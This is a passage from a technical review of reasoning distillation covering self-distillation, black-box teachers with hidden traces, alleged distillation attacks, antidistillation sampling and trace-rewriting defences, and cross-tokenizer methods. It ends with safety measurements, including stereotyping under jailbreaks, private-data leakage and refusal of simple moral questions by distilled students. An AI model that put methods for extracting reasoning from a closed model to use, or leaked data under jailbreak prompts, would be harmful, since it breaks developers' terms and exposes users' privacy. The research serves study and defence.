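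The first, SDPO, had done well on programming problems that were also in its training data, although the tests included cases the model hadn't seen. On problems kept entirely out of training, SDPO lowered three models' accuracy by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 points, while RL raised it by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6 points. SDPO also generalised worse across subjects. Training Qwen3-8B on one science subject with SDPO lowered its average accuracy on the other subjects and on a tool-use test by between 7 and 17 points, while RL raised it by about a point.

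The second method, OPSD, had reportedly improved performance in mathematics. Qwen3 models have a switch that turns long reasoning on or off. OPSD trained the student with reasoning off, but its teacher had reasoning on and could read a correct solution. Adhinarta and colleagues separated the effects of these two advantages. The table shows Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on three mathematics competitions.

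| Training | Tested with reasoning off | Tested with reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 63.1 |
| Teacher reasons, sees the correct solution | 33.1 | 65.0 |
| Teacher reasons, sees no solution | 44.6 | 65.3 |
| Teacher reasons, sees another problem's solution | 33.2 | 65.1 |
| Teacher doesn't reason, sees the correct solution | 19.5 | 64.6 |
| RL with reasoning off | 23.7 | 64.3 |
| Fine-tuning on fixed solutions | 50.0 | 63.0 |

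Showing the teacher the correct solution did not help. The student did just as well when the teacher saw the solution to a different problem, and much better when the teacher saw no solution. The teacher's reasoning mode made the difference, and the student already had that mode but with it switched off. After this training, the Qwen3 students wrote answers 2.7 to 5.8 times as long with reasoning nominally off. In up to 70% of responses, they also produced the marker that normally closes a reasoning section, although none was open. Without any training, Qwen3-8B would have scored 63.1% with its reasoning mode switched on.

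With reasoning on, every version of OPSD gained between 1.4 and 2.2 points. These gains may not be real, because the researchers reported each method's best checkpoint on these same tests, which tends to inflate small gains. With reasoning off, fine-tuning on fixed solutions did better than any version of OPSD, so using the student's own attempts gave no advantage in that setting.

These results concern a model that teaches itself, and a student may learn more from a stronger teacher. But the same confusion can arise whenever a reasoning model teaches a student whose own reasoning mode is off. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues kept reasoning off in both models, so the gains they measured can't have come from turning the student's reasoning back on.

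## What is lost when the teacher is a closed model?

A closed model runs on its developer's computers, and customers usually see only the text it returns. A model used to train a student in this way is called a black-box teacher. On-policy distillation also needs the teacher's probabilities for text the student wrote, which developers of closed models rarely provide.

| What the developer withholds | What a trainer could do with it | What the trainer has instead |
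|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the teacher privately or adapt it to the student | Paid access to the finished model |
| Token probabilities | Train on every likely next token and score the student's own attempts | The one token the teacher chose each time |
| Full reasoning trace | Train on each intermediate step | The answer and often a summary of the reasoning |

A closed model's answer can include a short worked solution as well as the final result. Its summary of the hidden reasoning leaves most of that reasoning out. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) found in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* that summaries from GPT-5.4 mini, a closed OpenAI model, were typically about 590 tokens long, roughly a quarter of the length of the hidden trace. One summary, for a problem about vectors, lists the calculations the model plans to do but doesn't show any of them worked out.

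Developers hide reasoning traces partly to stop competitors from training on them. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, in breach of the developers' terms of use. The agencies called this distillation the core of the companies' AI development and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. According to Javaheri and colleagues, DeepSeek's 2025 *Nature* paper on R1 rebutted similar earlier allegations.

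The AI company Anthropic had made similar allegations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These counts don't measure how much any student learned. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that a student's abilities also depend on how much compute its developer has for training.

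Hiding traces also affects ordinary customers. O'Shei (2026) objects in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that the first sign of an automated process going wrong often appears in a trace.

### Training without the teacher's probabilities

Losing access to the weights probably matters least of the three losses. Without the weights, a trainer can't adapt the teacher to the student. Lei and colleagues did this with TeacherGRPO, but it raised their Qwen student's average score by only about 4 points when the student learned from text.

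Losing the teacher's probabilities can hurt the student more. In *Beyond Imitation*, training with reverse KL divergence, which requires those probabilities, clearly beat ordinary fine-tuning. The size of the loss varies, since probabilities from a badly matched teacher can do more harm than good. An open teacher's probabilities can also be unusable if its tokens differ from the student's.

A trainer can still use the student's own attempts by training a second model to judge them. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. For each prompt $x$, the judge reads the teacher's response $y_T$ and the student's response $y_S$ and gives each a score $D$. The judge trains to score the teacher's response higher, with the loss

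$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{judge}} = -\log \sigma\big(D(x, y_T) - D(x, y_S)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference between the scores into a probability. If the teacher's response scores 2.0 and the student's scores 0.5, the judge is 82% confident about which is the teacher's, and its loss is 0.20. The student then trains with RL, using its own score as the reward. If it improves enough to score 1.9, the judge's confidence falls to 52% and its loss rises to 0.64, so the judge has to find subtler differences. Training the judge alongside the student makes it harder for the student to exploit a fixed weakness in the scoring.

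Ye and colleagues reported that this method beat fine-tuning on the teacher's text. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student scored about as well as its teacher, OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, when another model graded their responses to a set of user conversations.

This is weaker evidence about reasoning. The judge rewards responses that resemble the teacher's, but a response can closely resemble the teacher's and still be wrong, as with Gudibande and colleagues' imitations of ChatGPT. The judge also gives one score for the whole response, whereas a teacher's probabilities provide a score for every token. On problems with checkable answers, ordinary RL can provide a more reliable reward without a teacher.

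### Answers, summaries and full traces

Researchers need a teacher whose traces they can see to measure how much a student loses without them. Zhang and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1, which is open, and trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 problems in mathematics, science, programming and logic. One set trained on R1's answers alone, another on answers with summaries, and a third on answers with full traces, which averaged about 6,100 tokens. A small Qwen model wrote the summaries in a style close to GPT-5.4 mini's. The table shows the students' accuracy in per cent.

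| Training data | MATH-500: Qwen | Llama | JEEBench: Qwen | Llama | LiveCodeBench: Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 42.1 | 28.3 | 16.6 | 28.9 | 13.1 |
| Answers | 61.0 | 44.0 | 21.6 | 17.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 |
| Summaries and answers | 63.0 | 45.8 | 24.0 | 18.2 | 25.6 | 11.7 |
| Full traces and answers | 72.2 | 59.6 | 43.7 | 23.8 | 33.2 | 9.8 |

Training on answers alone lowered Qwen's MATH-500 score from 71.2% to 61.0%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Qwen's developers had already optimised the model for this kind of test, so further training could easily make it worse. The answers may also have taught it to write shorter solutions. Li and colleagues saw a similar decline when they trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on short worked solutions.

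Adding summaries to the answers raised accuracy by an average of only 1.6 points across the six columns, while adding full traces raised it by 10.6. Even with the summaries, Qwen scored lower on all three tests than it had before this training. If R1 had been a closed model, a developer using its visible output in this way would have done better not to train Qwen at all.

Even the full traces transferred only part of R1's ability. On JEEBench, where R1 scored 87.1%, Qwen closed about 26% of its gap to the teacher. On MATH-500, it gained one point, or five questions, which could easily be chance. All of the training lowered Llama's programming score, possibly because the traces were mostly in a mathematical style poorly suited to the test. These comparisons used far less data than DeepSeek used to train its own students, so they don't establish the limit of what full traces can transfer.

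*Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026) found the same order in a larger experiment, which used about 283,000 correct traces from each of two open teachers. Other models compressed these traces to between 9% and 21% of their original length. Students of every size learned less from the compressed traces than from the full ones, and least from answers alone. But compression also made training 2 to 7.6 times faster and the students' outputs 3 to 19 times shorter, so a developer who needs a cheap model may accept some loss of accuracy.

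The simple methods did much worse when Zhang and colleagues trained the same students on output from GPT-5.4 mini, a teacher that was actually closed. Llama's MATH-500 score fell from 42.1% to 13.0% with answers alone and 16.4% with summaries added. Qwen scored 68.4% with answers alone but only 19.8% with summaries added. GPT-5.4 mini and R1 scored almost the same on the test (91.4% and 91.6%), so the teacher's ability can't explain the drop.

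Both students also scored below 2% on LiveCodeBench after this training, so they may have stopped giving answers in a usable form. Training on the summaries may have taught them to announce calculations without doing them. But R1 summaries of much the same style and length caused no such collapse, so something about GPT-5.4 mini's answers probably contributed too.

### Do exact traces still matter after RL?

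Developers often follow distillation with RL, which could make up for poorer traces. Two experiments in late 2026 led to apparently opposite conclusions about whether it does.

In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* argued that exact traces need protection because they transfer security skills. OpenAI had one of its strongest models do programming and defensive security tasks, then trained two copies of the same student, one on the summaries that users can see and the other on the full traces. Both copies then received a small amount of RL.

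The scores below come from a 2026 Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に*. ExploitBench measures how well a model can exploit known software flaws, and SEC-bench Pro is another security benchmark. The student models could use up to about 520,000 tokens, by a weighted measure of output.

| Test | Summaries, before RL | Full traces, before RL | Summaries, after RL | Full traces, after RL |
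|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 13.9 | 20.3 | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro | 1.5 | 13.3 | 30.6 | 38.4 |

RL narrowed the gap on SEC-bench Pro from 11.8 points to 7.8, but widened it on ExploitBench from 6.4 to 9.8. OpenAI has a commercial interest in keeping its traces private, though it also reports a result that favours summaries. When the students had only about 16,000 tokens after RL, the one trained on summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench and the one trained on full traces scored 13.6%.

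Two months earlier, Javaheri and colleagues had found that, after RL, it made little difference whether a student had learned from the teacher's exact traces or from approximate ones, which were also written out at length but didn't reproduce the teacher's exact reasoning. Their student was Llama-3.2-3B, and one of their teachers was an RL-trained version of the open model Qwen2.5-14B. Before its own RL training, the student scored lower with approximate traces. Afterward, the two versions scored essentially the same on MATH-500 and Minerva Math, and both beat a student trained with RL alone. The results were similar with two closed teachers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini.

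RL might remove the difference because it needs only occasional successes to learn from. A student trained on approximate traces may solve hard problems less often at first, but it still solves some, and with enough training it can catch up. The small amount of RL in OpenAI's experiment may have ended before that happened.

A more basic difference is that OpenAI's student trained on summaries, while Javaheri and colleagues' student trained on full-length approximate traces. Zhang and colleagues tested both kinds of data with R1 as the teacher, without RL. Qwen scored 63.0% on MATH-500 with summaries, 71.8% with approximate traces and 72.2% with exact ones. On JEEBench, it scored 24.0%, 36.3% and 43.7%. Approximate traces closed most of the gap between summaries and exact traces for Qwen, but only about a third of it for Llama on MATH-500. Training on raw summaries could explain much of OpenAI's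 result, although exact traces can still have an advantage over approximate ones.

How much is lost may also depend on the subject. A mathematical answer often contains most of the steps in the argument. But a model searching for a flaw in a program may try many things that fail, and the final answer or a short summary may leave out what it learned from them. Javaheri and colleagues expect approximate traces to work for long programming tasks as well, because the model produces many visible intermediate outputs. They tested only mathematics, so this is still a guess.

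Javaheri and colleagues' student had only 3 billion parameters. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* found no benefit from long traces at that size, so the student may have been unable to use the extra detail in exact traces. A larger student might benefit more from exact reasoning, both before and after RL.

Limits on answer length could also explain part of the disagreement. OpenAI's student benefited from full traces when it could reason at length, but did worse with them on ExploitBench when it couldn't. Javaheri and colleagues limited answers to 2,048 tokens, far below even OpenAI's 16,000-token setting, so their experiment may have missed an advantage that appears only in long answers.

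The two results are compatible, since approximate traces can be good enough for small students on short mathematics problems even if summaries alone are a poor substitute on long security tasks. To separate the causes of the difference, researchers would need to train the same student on summaries, approximate traces and exact traces from long programming tasks, and continue RL until the scores stopped improving.

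### Traces altered to teach badly

A developer can also show the full trace but change it so that students learn less from it. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this one token at a time. When the teacher has several acceptable next tokens, the method favours those that would most harm a student trained on them.

The developer doesn't know which student will train on the traces, so it uses another model as a stand-in. Let $\theta$ be the stand-in's weights and $\ell(\theta)$ its loss on the task the developer wants to protect. Training on a token $t$ shifts the weights in the direction that makes $t$ more probable. For a small training step, the resulting change in the loss is proportional to

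$$\Delta(t) = \big\langle \nabla \ell(\theta),\ \nabla \log p_\theta(t) \big\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. If $\Delta(t)$ is positive, learning the token makes the student worse at the task.

Computing this directly would take a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary. Savani and colleagues instead compute the gradient of the loss once, $g = \nabla\ell(\theta)$, and make two copies of the stand-in. They move one copy's weights slightly towards a higher loss and the other's towards a lower loss, then compare the probabilities the two copies give each token:

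$$\hat\Delta(t) = \frac{\log p_{\theta+\epsilon g}(t) - \log p_{\theta-\epsilon g}(t)}{2\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number. A token that is more probable under the worse copy is one that would push a student towards becoming worse. The teacher then draws its next token from

$$P(t) \propto p_T(t)^{1/\tau}\, e^{\lambda \hat\Delta(t)}$$

Here $p_T$ is the teacher's ordinary probability, $\tau$ is the usual temperature, which makes the choice more random as it rises, and $\lambda$ controls the strength of the defence. Suppose the teacher assigns two tokens probabilities of 55% and 45%, and $\hat\Delta$ is −1 for the first and 1 for the second. With $\tau = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the probabilities become 31% and 69%. Both tokens were reasonable choices, but the teacher now usually produces the more harmful one.

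Savani and colleagues tested antidistillation with DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model as the teacher and Llama-3.2-3B as the student. The stand-in for the student came from a different model family. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the teacher scored 72%, and a student trained on its ordinary traces scored 52%. At a setting that lowered the teacher's accuracy by 4%, antidistillation reduced the student's score to as little as 40%. Raising the temperature enough to cause the same loss in the teacher left the student at about 52%, so the harm came from which tokens antidistillation changed, not from randomness in general.

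This is direct evidence that a good problem-solver can write traces that are poor teaching material. The changes to the traces may not be small, however. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, found that antidistillation often produced unnatural or incoherent text at settings strong enough to work. Javaheri and colleagues found that settings that harmed the student usually harmed the teacher a lot too.

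Javaheri and colleagues then tested whether the damage persists after RL. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on traces with low, mild and high levels of antidistillation, which reduced the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. All three made the student worse immediately after distillation. After RL, the students with low and mild levels scored almost the same as one trained on unaltered traces, and higher than one trained with RL alone. The damage from the high level remained, but at that level the teacher was giving very poor solutions.

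The recovery fits Misra and colleagues' finding that RL repaired students trained on corrupt solutions. However, distilling this student before RL had barely improved on RL alone, so there was little benefit for antidistillation to remove. Javaheri and colleagues' Llama student gained more from distilling first, so it would have been a more sensitive test.

Changing the meaning of a trace may do more harm than changing individual tokens. Ma and colleagues had another language model rewrite the traces to make them less useful for training, while keeping the answers correct and the text coherent. This lowered students' accuracy by up to 61.3%, while the teacher's accuracy stayed the same or improved. Ding and colleagues (2025) had earlier removed the teacher's remarks to itself and moved conclusions ahead of the steps that led to them, but this had a more limited effect.

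In Ma and colleagues' experiments, stronger students lost more accuracy, possibly because they were better at learning the faulty patterns, and perhaps also because they had more accuracy to lose. The experiments focused on supervised fine-tuning, so the size of the initial drop doesn't show how well the defence would work against a developer who continued with RL.

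## What changes when teacher and student belong to different model families?

A student can train on text from any teacher, so a developer with a Llama student can use reasoning traces from Qwen or DeepSeek. But models from different families divide text into different tokens, write in different styles, and learned different things in pretraining, the first stage of training on general text. The difference in tokens matters only when the student trains on the teacher's probabilities, while differences in style and prior knowledge can also affect training on plain text.

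### One sentence, two tokenizers

A tokenizer is a program that divides text into tokens. In an example from Hugging Face's *Unlocking On-Policy Distillation for Any Model Family* (2025), one tokenizer divides "Hugging Face is awesome!" into three tokens and another divides it into four.

| Position | Tokenizer A | Tokenizer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hugging Face | Hugging |
| 2 | is | Face |
| 3 | awesome! | is |
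| 4 | – | awesome! |

Suppose the teacher's tokenizer encodes "Hugging Face" as one token, while the student's splits it into "Hugging" and "Face". At the second position, the teacher predicts what follows "Hugging Face", but the student predicts what follows "Hugging". If the teacher gives "is" a probability of 0.6, that doesn't indicate how probable the student should make "Face". If the student's vocabulary also lacks a single token for "Hugging Face", the student has no probability for that token to compare with the teacher's. *CSD* (2026) describes aligning the positions and finding matching outcomes in the two vocabularies as separate problems.

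Vocabulary overlap varies widely between model families. Of all the distinct tokens in the Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 vocabularies, 64% appear in both, compared with 6% for Gemma 3 and Qwen3.

### Aligning the probabilities

El Haddad and Colombo (2024) and their co-authors proposed Universal Logit Distillation (ULD) in *Towards Cross-Tokenizer Distillation*. ULD ignores which token is which. At each position, it sorts the teacher's probabilities from highest to lowest, does the same for the student's, and adds up the differences:

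$$\text{distance} = \sum_i \left|\,p_{(i)} - q_{(i)}\,\right|$$

Here $p_{(i)}$ is the teacher's $i$-th highest probability and $q_{(i)}$ is the student's. Training minimises the ordinary loss on the teacher's text plus 1.5 times this distance.

Suppose the teacher gives "12" a probability of 0.7, "15" 0.2 and "20" 0.1, while the student gives "20" 0.7, "12" 0.2 and "15" 0.1. The sorted probabilities are identical, so the distance is zero, even though the two models have different most likely answers. ULD therefore conveys how confident the teacher was, but not which tokens its probabilities belonged to. The student learns which token the teacher produced only from the ordinary loss. ULD also pairs tokens by their position in the sequence and drops the end of the longer sequence. In the example sentence, it would compare the teacher's "is" with the student's "Face", and every later token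 would be off by one position.

Hugging Face's successor, GOLD, groups tokens until the teacher's and student's groups cover the same text. If the student gives "Hugging" a probability of 0.5 and then "Face" 0.8, the pair counts as one unit with a probability of 0.4. GOLD directly compares tokens that are spelled the same in both vocabularies and sorts only the rest. *X-Token* (Sreenivas, Hanasoge and colleagues, 2026) found that such methods can still suppress tokens that are important for the task but missing from the shared vocabulary.

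*SimCT* (2026) extends direct comparison to words that the two tokenizers split differently. A teacher might split "happy" into "hap" and "py", and a student into "ha", "pp" and "y". SimCT treats the whole word as one unit because it is the shortest stretch of text that begins and ends at a token boundary for both models. The unit's score is the average log-probability of its tokens. If the teacher's tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, and the student's have 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the word has a probability of 0.40 under the teacher and 0.27 under the student. The averages correspond to 0.63 and 0.65 per token. Averaging keeps words with many tokens from looking improbable, but here it gives the student a slightly higher score even though the word is more probable under the teacher.

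As *CSD* points out, combining probabilities in this way loses some detail about how the teacher divided its probability among alternative continuations. *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (2025) shows how to avoid this loss by computing the exact probability a model assigns to a text under another model's tokenizer, but the general version of the method needs a lot of time and memory.

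### Do aligned probabilities beat plain text?

In its original tests, ULD beat training on the teacher's text in 28 of 30 comparisons, by an average of 0.7 to 2.4 points depending on the task. The tasks were question answering and summarisation, with students of 350 to 560 million parameters, so the result is weak evidence about long reasoning.

GOLD's main test was Countdown, an arithmetic game. Hugging Face trained three students on-policy with Qwen3-4B as the teacher, which scored 71%. Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose vocabulary is almost identical to the teacher's, reached 65%. Llama-3.2-1B rose from 2% to 42%, about a fifth higher than with RL, while Gemma-3-1B rose only from 2% to 3%. Hugging Face attributes the weaker results to lower vocabulary overlap, but it tested only one student at each level of overlap, and the students differed in many other ways. A bug may also have lowered Llama's score.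 GOLD's original code could misalign a whole text when only one of the two tokenizers added a marker at the start, which can happen with this pair because Llama 3's tokenizer adds one and Qwen3's doesn't. Hugging Face fixed the bug in June 2026.

*SimCT* makes a broader comparison, averaging scores over two mathematics and two programming tests. Each student first trained on 10,000 of the teacher's solutions, then continued training on-policy with one of several alignment methods.

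| Teacher and student | Before training | Teacher's text | Then shared tokens only | Then GOLD | Then SimCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B to Gemma-2-2B | 30.9 | 30.9 | 31.1 | 32.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Phi-4-mini | 50.9 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 53.9 | 55.1 |
| Phi-4-mini to Gemma-2-2B | 30.9 | 31.1 | 31.5 | 32.1 | 32.6 |

SimCT scored 1.5 to 3.8 points higher than training on text alone, but some of that gain may come from the extra training. A comparison with the version that used only shared tokens is fairer, since both trained on-policy. SimCT beat that version by 1.1 to 3.0 points, averaged over five training runs. Good alignment therefore helps, but it didn't make up for a large difference in ability. Phi-4-mini closed half of its gap to Qwen2.5-7B, while Gemma closed only 7%.

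*TokAlign* (2025) gave the student the teacher's vocabulary before distillation. Training on the teacher's probabilities then clearly beat training on its text. In *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface*, Singh, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared models through bytes, the units in which computers store text. Their simple method matched or beat more complex ones on several tests, but no method improved results consistently. They call the problem largely unsolved.

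### Wording the student finds familiar

A student training on plain text avoids the tokenizer problem but still has to learn from the teacher's style. In *From Weeks to Hours*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to measure how familiar that style is to the student. They ask each candidate teacher to restate a problem in its own words, then compute the student's average surprisal over the first 100 tokens of the restatement. They call the average over many problems the rephrasing loss and choose the teacher with the lowest loss.

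Every teacher rewords the same problems, so differences in the loss should mostly reflect wording. Low surprisal on the reasoning, however, could mean that the teacher's reasoning contains nothing new for the student. The Rank-Surprisal Ratio tries to correct for this.

To test the measure, Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on each of six teachers' answers to the same 1,000 mathematics problems. The table shows the student's average accuracy on four benchmarks and its surprisal at the opening of each teacher's traces, written without any request to reword the problem.

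| Teacher | Surprisal of ordinary opening | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 1.30 | 43.6 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 1.83 | 37.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.00 | 34.4 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 1.00 | 24.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1.35 | 14.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.77 | 14.5 |

The surprisal of ordinary openings was almost unrelated to accuracy, with a rank correlation of about −0.1. One reason is that some teachers begin by restating the problem, while others, such as the Gemma 4 models, start solving it at once. Rephrasing loss tracked accuracy much better. Jin and colleagues report that students scored lower as it rose, and it correctly picked out QwQ-32B.

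This result is promising for a test that takes so little compute, but it comes from only six teachers and one student. QwQ-32B has also been a good teacher for nearly every student in other studies, so selecting it doesn't show that the measure can match a teacher to a particular student. The experiment also doesn't prove that wording caused the differences, because the teachers' reasoning varied too. *Shape of Thought* provides more direct evidence about wording, since paraphrasing human solutions in a more familiar style improved its students.

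Sharing a developer with the student did not ensure that a teacher suited it. QwQ-32B and Qwen3.6-27B both come from the student's developer, but the students trained on their answers scored 29 points apart. The one trained on Qwen3.6-27B's answers solved no AIME problems. Jin and colleagues limited the teachers' answers to 16,384 tokens, so a teacher that writes longer traces may have supplied many unfinished ones. Trace length, rather than style, could then explain the failure.

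### Teachers of equal strength

Isolating the effect of model family requires comparing equally strong teachers. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* allows this comparison because it trained every student on traces from every teacher. The table groups six of its eleven teachers by their own average score on four mathematics benchmarks. Four students were Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and one was Llama-3.1-8B.

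| Teacher | Teacher's score | Average of four Qwen students | Llama student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 54.3 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 91.2 | 49.2 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1 | 52.5 | 28.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 83.4 | 46.3 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.5 | 55.5 | 26.5 |
| Nemotron-Super | 82.3 | 52.5 | 23.7 |

Among the three strongest teachers, DeepSeek-R1 ranked between the two Qwen teachers in how well it taught the Qwen students. The two Qwen teachers differed by 5 points.

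Qwen3-8B was a better teacher than the equally strong Nemotron-Super, by 2.8 points with the Llama student and 3.0 points with the Qwen students. Because Nemotron-Super is built from a Llama model, a family effect should have favoured it with the Llama student. Qwen3-8B seems to be the better teacher regardless of family, although Nemotron-Super's later training may also have left it with a style unlike Llama's.

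The results for gpt-oss-20b are similar. The researchers suggest that teachers from distant families do worse because their reasoning is unfamiliar. But gpt-oss-20b was a poor teacher for both the Qwen and Llama students, while R1, which is also from neither family, was a good one.

One sign of a family effect is that R1, as a teacher, trailed Qwen3-30B-Thinking by 1.9 points with the Qwen students but led it by 1.4 with the Llama student. This difference of about 3 points could mean that Qwen students learn a little more easily from Qwen teachers. With only one Llama student, it could equally be a peculiarity of that model.

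### When the student copies an outside teacher's probabilities

Family seems to matter more in on-policy distillation, where the teacher scores the student's own text. In *CompassOPD*, Gu, Si and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with two teachers of similar ability, one from Qwen3 and one from Qwen3.5. They count these releases as separate families, although both have the same developer. The student kept improving with the Qwen3 teacher but soon levelled off with the Qwen3.5 teacher, even after they fine-tuned it on that teacher's traces and aligned the tokens.

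Using a stronger teacher from another family didn't help either. Qwen3.5-35B outscored Qwen3.5-4B by 16.7 points, but their students scored only 0.1 points apart. Gu and colleagues then had Qwen3.5-0.8B, which reasons less well than the student, score the same text. On 70% of the text units, it pushed the student in the same direction as the 35-billion-parameter model did. Most of the strong teacher's influence therefore seemed to come from its family's general preferences.

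To separate these preferences from ability, the researchers split the teacher's score in two:

$$\ell_T - \ell_S = (\ell_R - \ell_S) + (\ell_T - \ell_R)$$

Here $\ell$ is the log-probability of a piece of text under the strong teacher $T$, the student $S$ or a weak model $R$ from the teacher's family. The first bracket is the difference between families, and the second is what changes as the teacher's family becomes more capable. Suppose the log-probabilities are −2.2 for the teacher, −1.0 for the student and −3.0 for the weak model. The ordinary score is the teacher's value minus the student's, or −1.2, so training makes the text less likely. But the teacher's log-probability is 0.8 higher than the weak model's. CompassOPD trains on this 0.8 instead, with a penalty for moving too far from the original student.

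The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks. Both on-policy methods started from the student fine-tuned on text.

| Teacher | Student | Before training | Teacher's text | Then ordinary on-policy | Then CompassOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 26.2 | 28.8 | 34.9 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | OLMo-3-7B | 12.8 | 30.4 | 32.9 | 34.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Granite-4.1-3B | 12.7 | 24.4 | 25.4 | 30.9 |
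| Qwen3-30B | Granite-4.1-3B | 12.7 | 24.7 | 28.7 | 31.9 |
| Ministral-3-14B | Granite-4.1-3B | 12.7 | 22.7 | 24.1 | 26.6 |

With Qwen3.5-35B as teacher, ordinary on-policy training added 6 points for Qwen3-4B, the teacher's closest relative, and only 1 to 3 points for the other students. Training on text showed the opposite pattern, adding 12 to 18 points for the two unrelated students and less than 3 for Qwen3-4B, which started much higher. Gains also varied between teachers from outside the student's family. Granite gained four times as much from on-policy training with Qwen3-30B as with Qwen3.5-35B.

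CompassOPD improved on ordinary on-policy training by 1.8 to 5.5 points. Restoring the difference between families step by step removed most of Granite's gain, which is good evidence that the difference was harmful. Teacher strength also mattered again, as Granite scored 26.5% with a 2-billion-parameter teacher and 30.9% with the 35-billion one. The same correction might also help within a family, so some of the gain may not be specific to training across families.

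Wang and colleagues, who studied combining RL with teacher guidance, saw a similar weakness when a 1.5-billion-parameter student learned from a model in another family. On-policy distillation improved the student less than RL did, and adding distillation to RL didn't reliably help.

### Why Qwen results may not carry over to Llama

The student's model family affects its final score much more than the teacher's family does. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Qwen2.5-7B scored 19 to 26 points higher than Llama-3.1-8B after training on the same traces, whichever of the eleven teachers wrote them. Even Qwen2.5-3B, less than half Llama's size, outscored it with every teacher.

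These are final scores, not gains, so they include what each model could do before training. Qwen models usually start with more mathematical ability, and a few thousand traces can bring it out. A Llama student may need far more examples because it has more to learn. DeepSeek's smaller Llama student, trained on 800,000 examples, did nearly as well as its Qwen student of similar size. A finding that a thousand examples are enough, or that wrong traces work nearly as well as correct ones, is therefore much more likely to hold for Qwen than for Llama.

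Some Qwen models may also have seen benchmark problems, or close variants of them, in pretraining. Distillation could then help a student recall solutions rather than work them out. Jin and colleagues removed near-copies of test questions from their training data, but filtering can't remove what a student has already learned. El Haddad and Colombo warn of the same problem with a non-Qwen student, Bloomz, which had already trained on SQuAD, one of their tests.

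New competition problems offer a partial check on whether earlier exposure explains Qwen's lead. In Gu and colleagues' study, Qwen3-4B scored 24.8% on AIME 2024 before any distillation and 18.1% on AIME 2026, which took place after the model's release. OLMo and Granite did slightly better on the newer problems, and Qwen's lead over them shrank from about 20 points to about 12. Earlier exposure may explain some of Qwen's drop, though 6.7 points is only two problems out of 30. Most of the lead remained on problems Qwen couldn't have seen, so it probably reflects real mathematical ability, even if Qwen acquired that ability from similar material.

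When a student trains on a teacher's text, most of the apparent effect of model family disappears if the teachers being compared are equally strong. The remaining difference in accuracy was perhaps 3 points in one comparison and zero in another. Differences in trace length and style could explain even the 3 points, and no experiment here held both constant. When a student trains on a teacher's probabilities, crossing families does reduce accuracy. Better token alignment recovered 1 to 3 points, and removing the teacher family's general preferences recovered about 2 to 5. These estimates don't cover hidden traits, which may pass only between related models.

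## Do a teacher's safety behaviour and flaws transfer with its reasoning?

Developers usually train a chat model to refuse dangerous requests, protect private data and avoid insulting people. Reasoning distillation data seldom includes many examples of this behaviour. Keeping only traces with correct mathematical answers selects for ability, and traces from a safe teacher and an unsafe one can pass this filter equally well. A student may therefore fail to learn the teacher's good behaviour, lose some of its own, or pick up a bad trait that nobody reading the traces would notice.

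### Distilled students and ordinary chat models

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared four of DeepSeek's R1 students (1.5 to 14 billion parameters) with instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models. The table shows average percentages, and lower is better in every row.

| Measure | Instruction-tuned models | Distilled students |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, benign prompt | 17.72 | 20.28 |
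| Toxicity, prompt forbids it | 13.46 | 13.77 |
| Stereotyping, benign prompt | 4.91 | 10.50 |
| Stereotyping, jailbreak naming no group | 1.82 | 8.75 |
| Private data leaked, direct request | 86.30 | 81.47 |
| Private data leaked, after examples of refusing | 22.36 | 5.12 |
| Private data leaked, after examples of disclosing | 96.53 | 49.70 |
| Refusal to judge simple moral questions | 0.52 | 32.00 |

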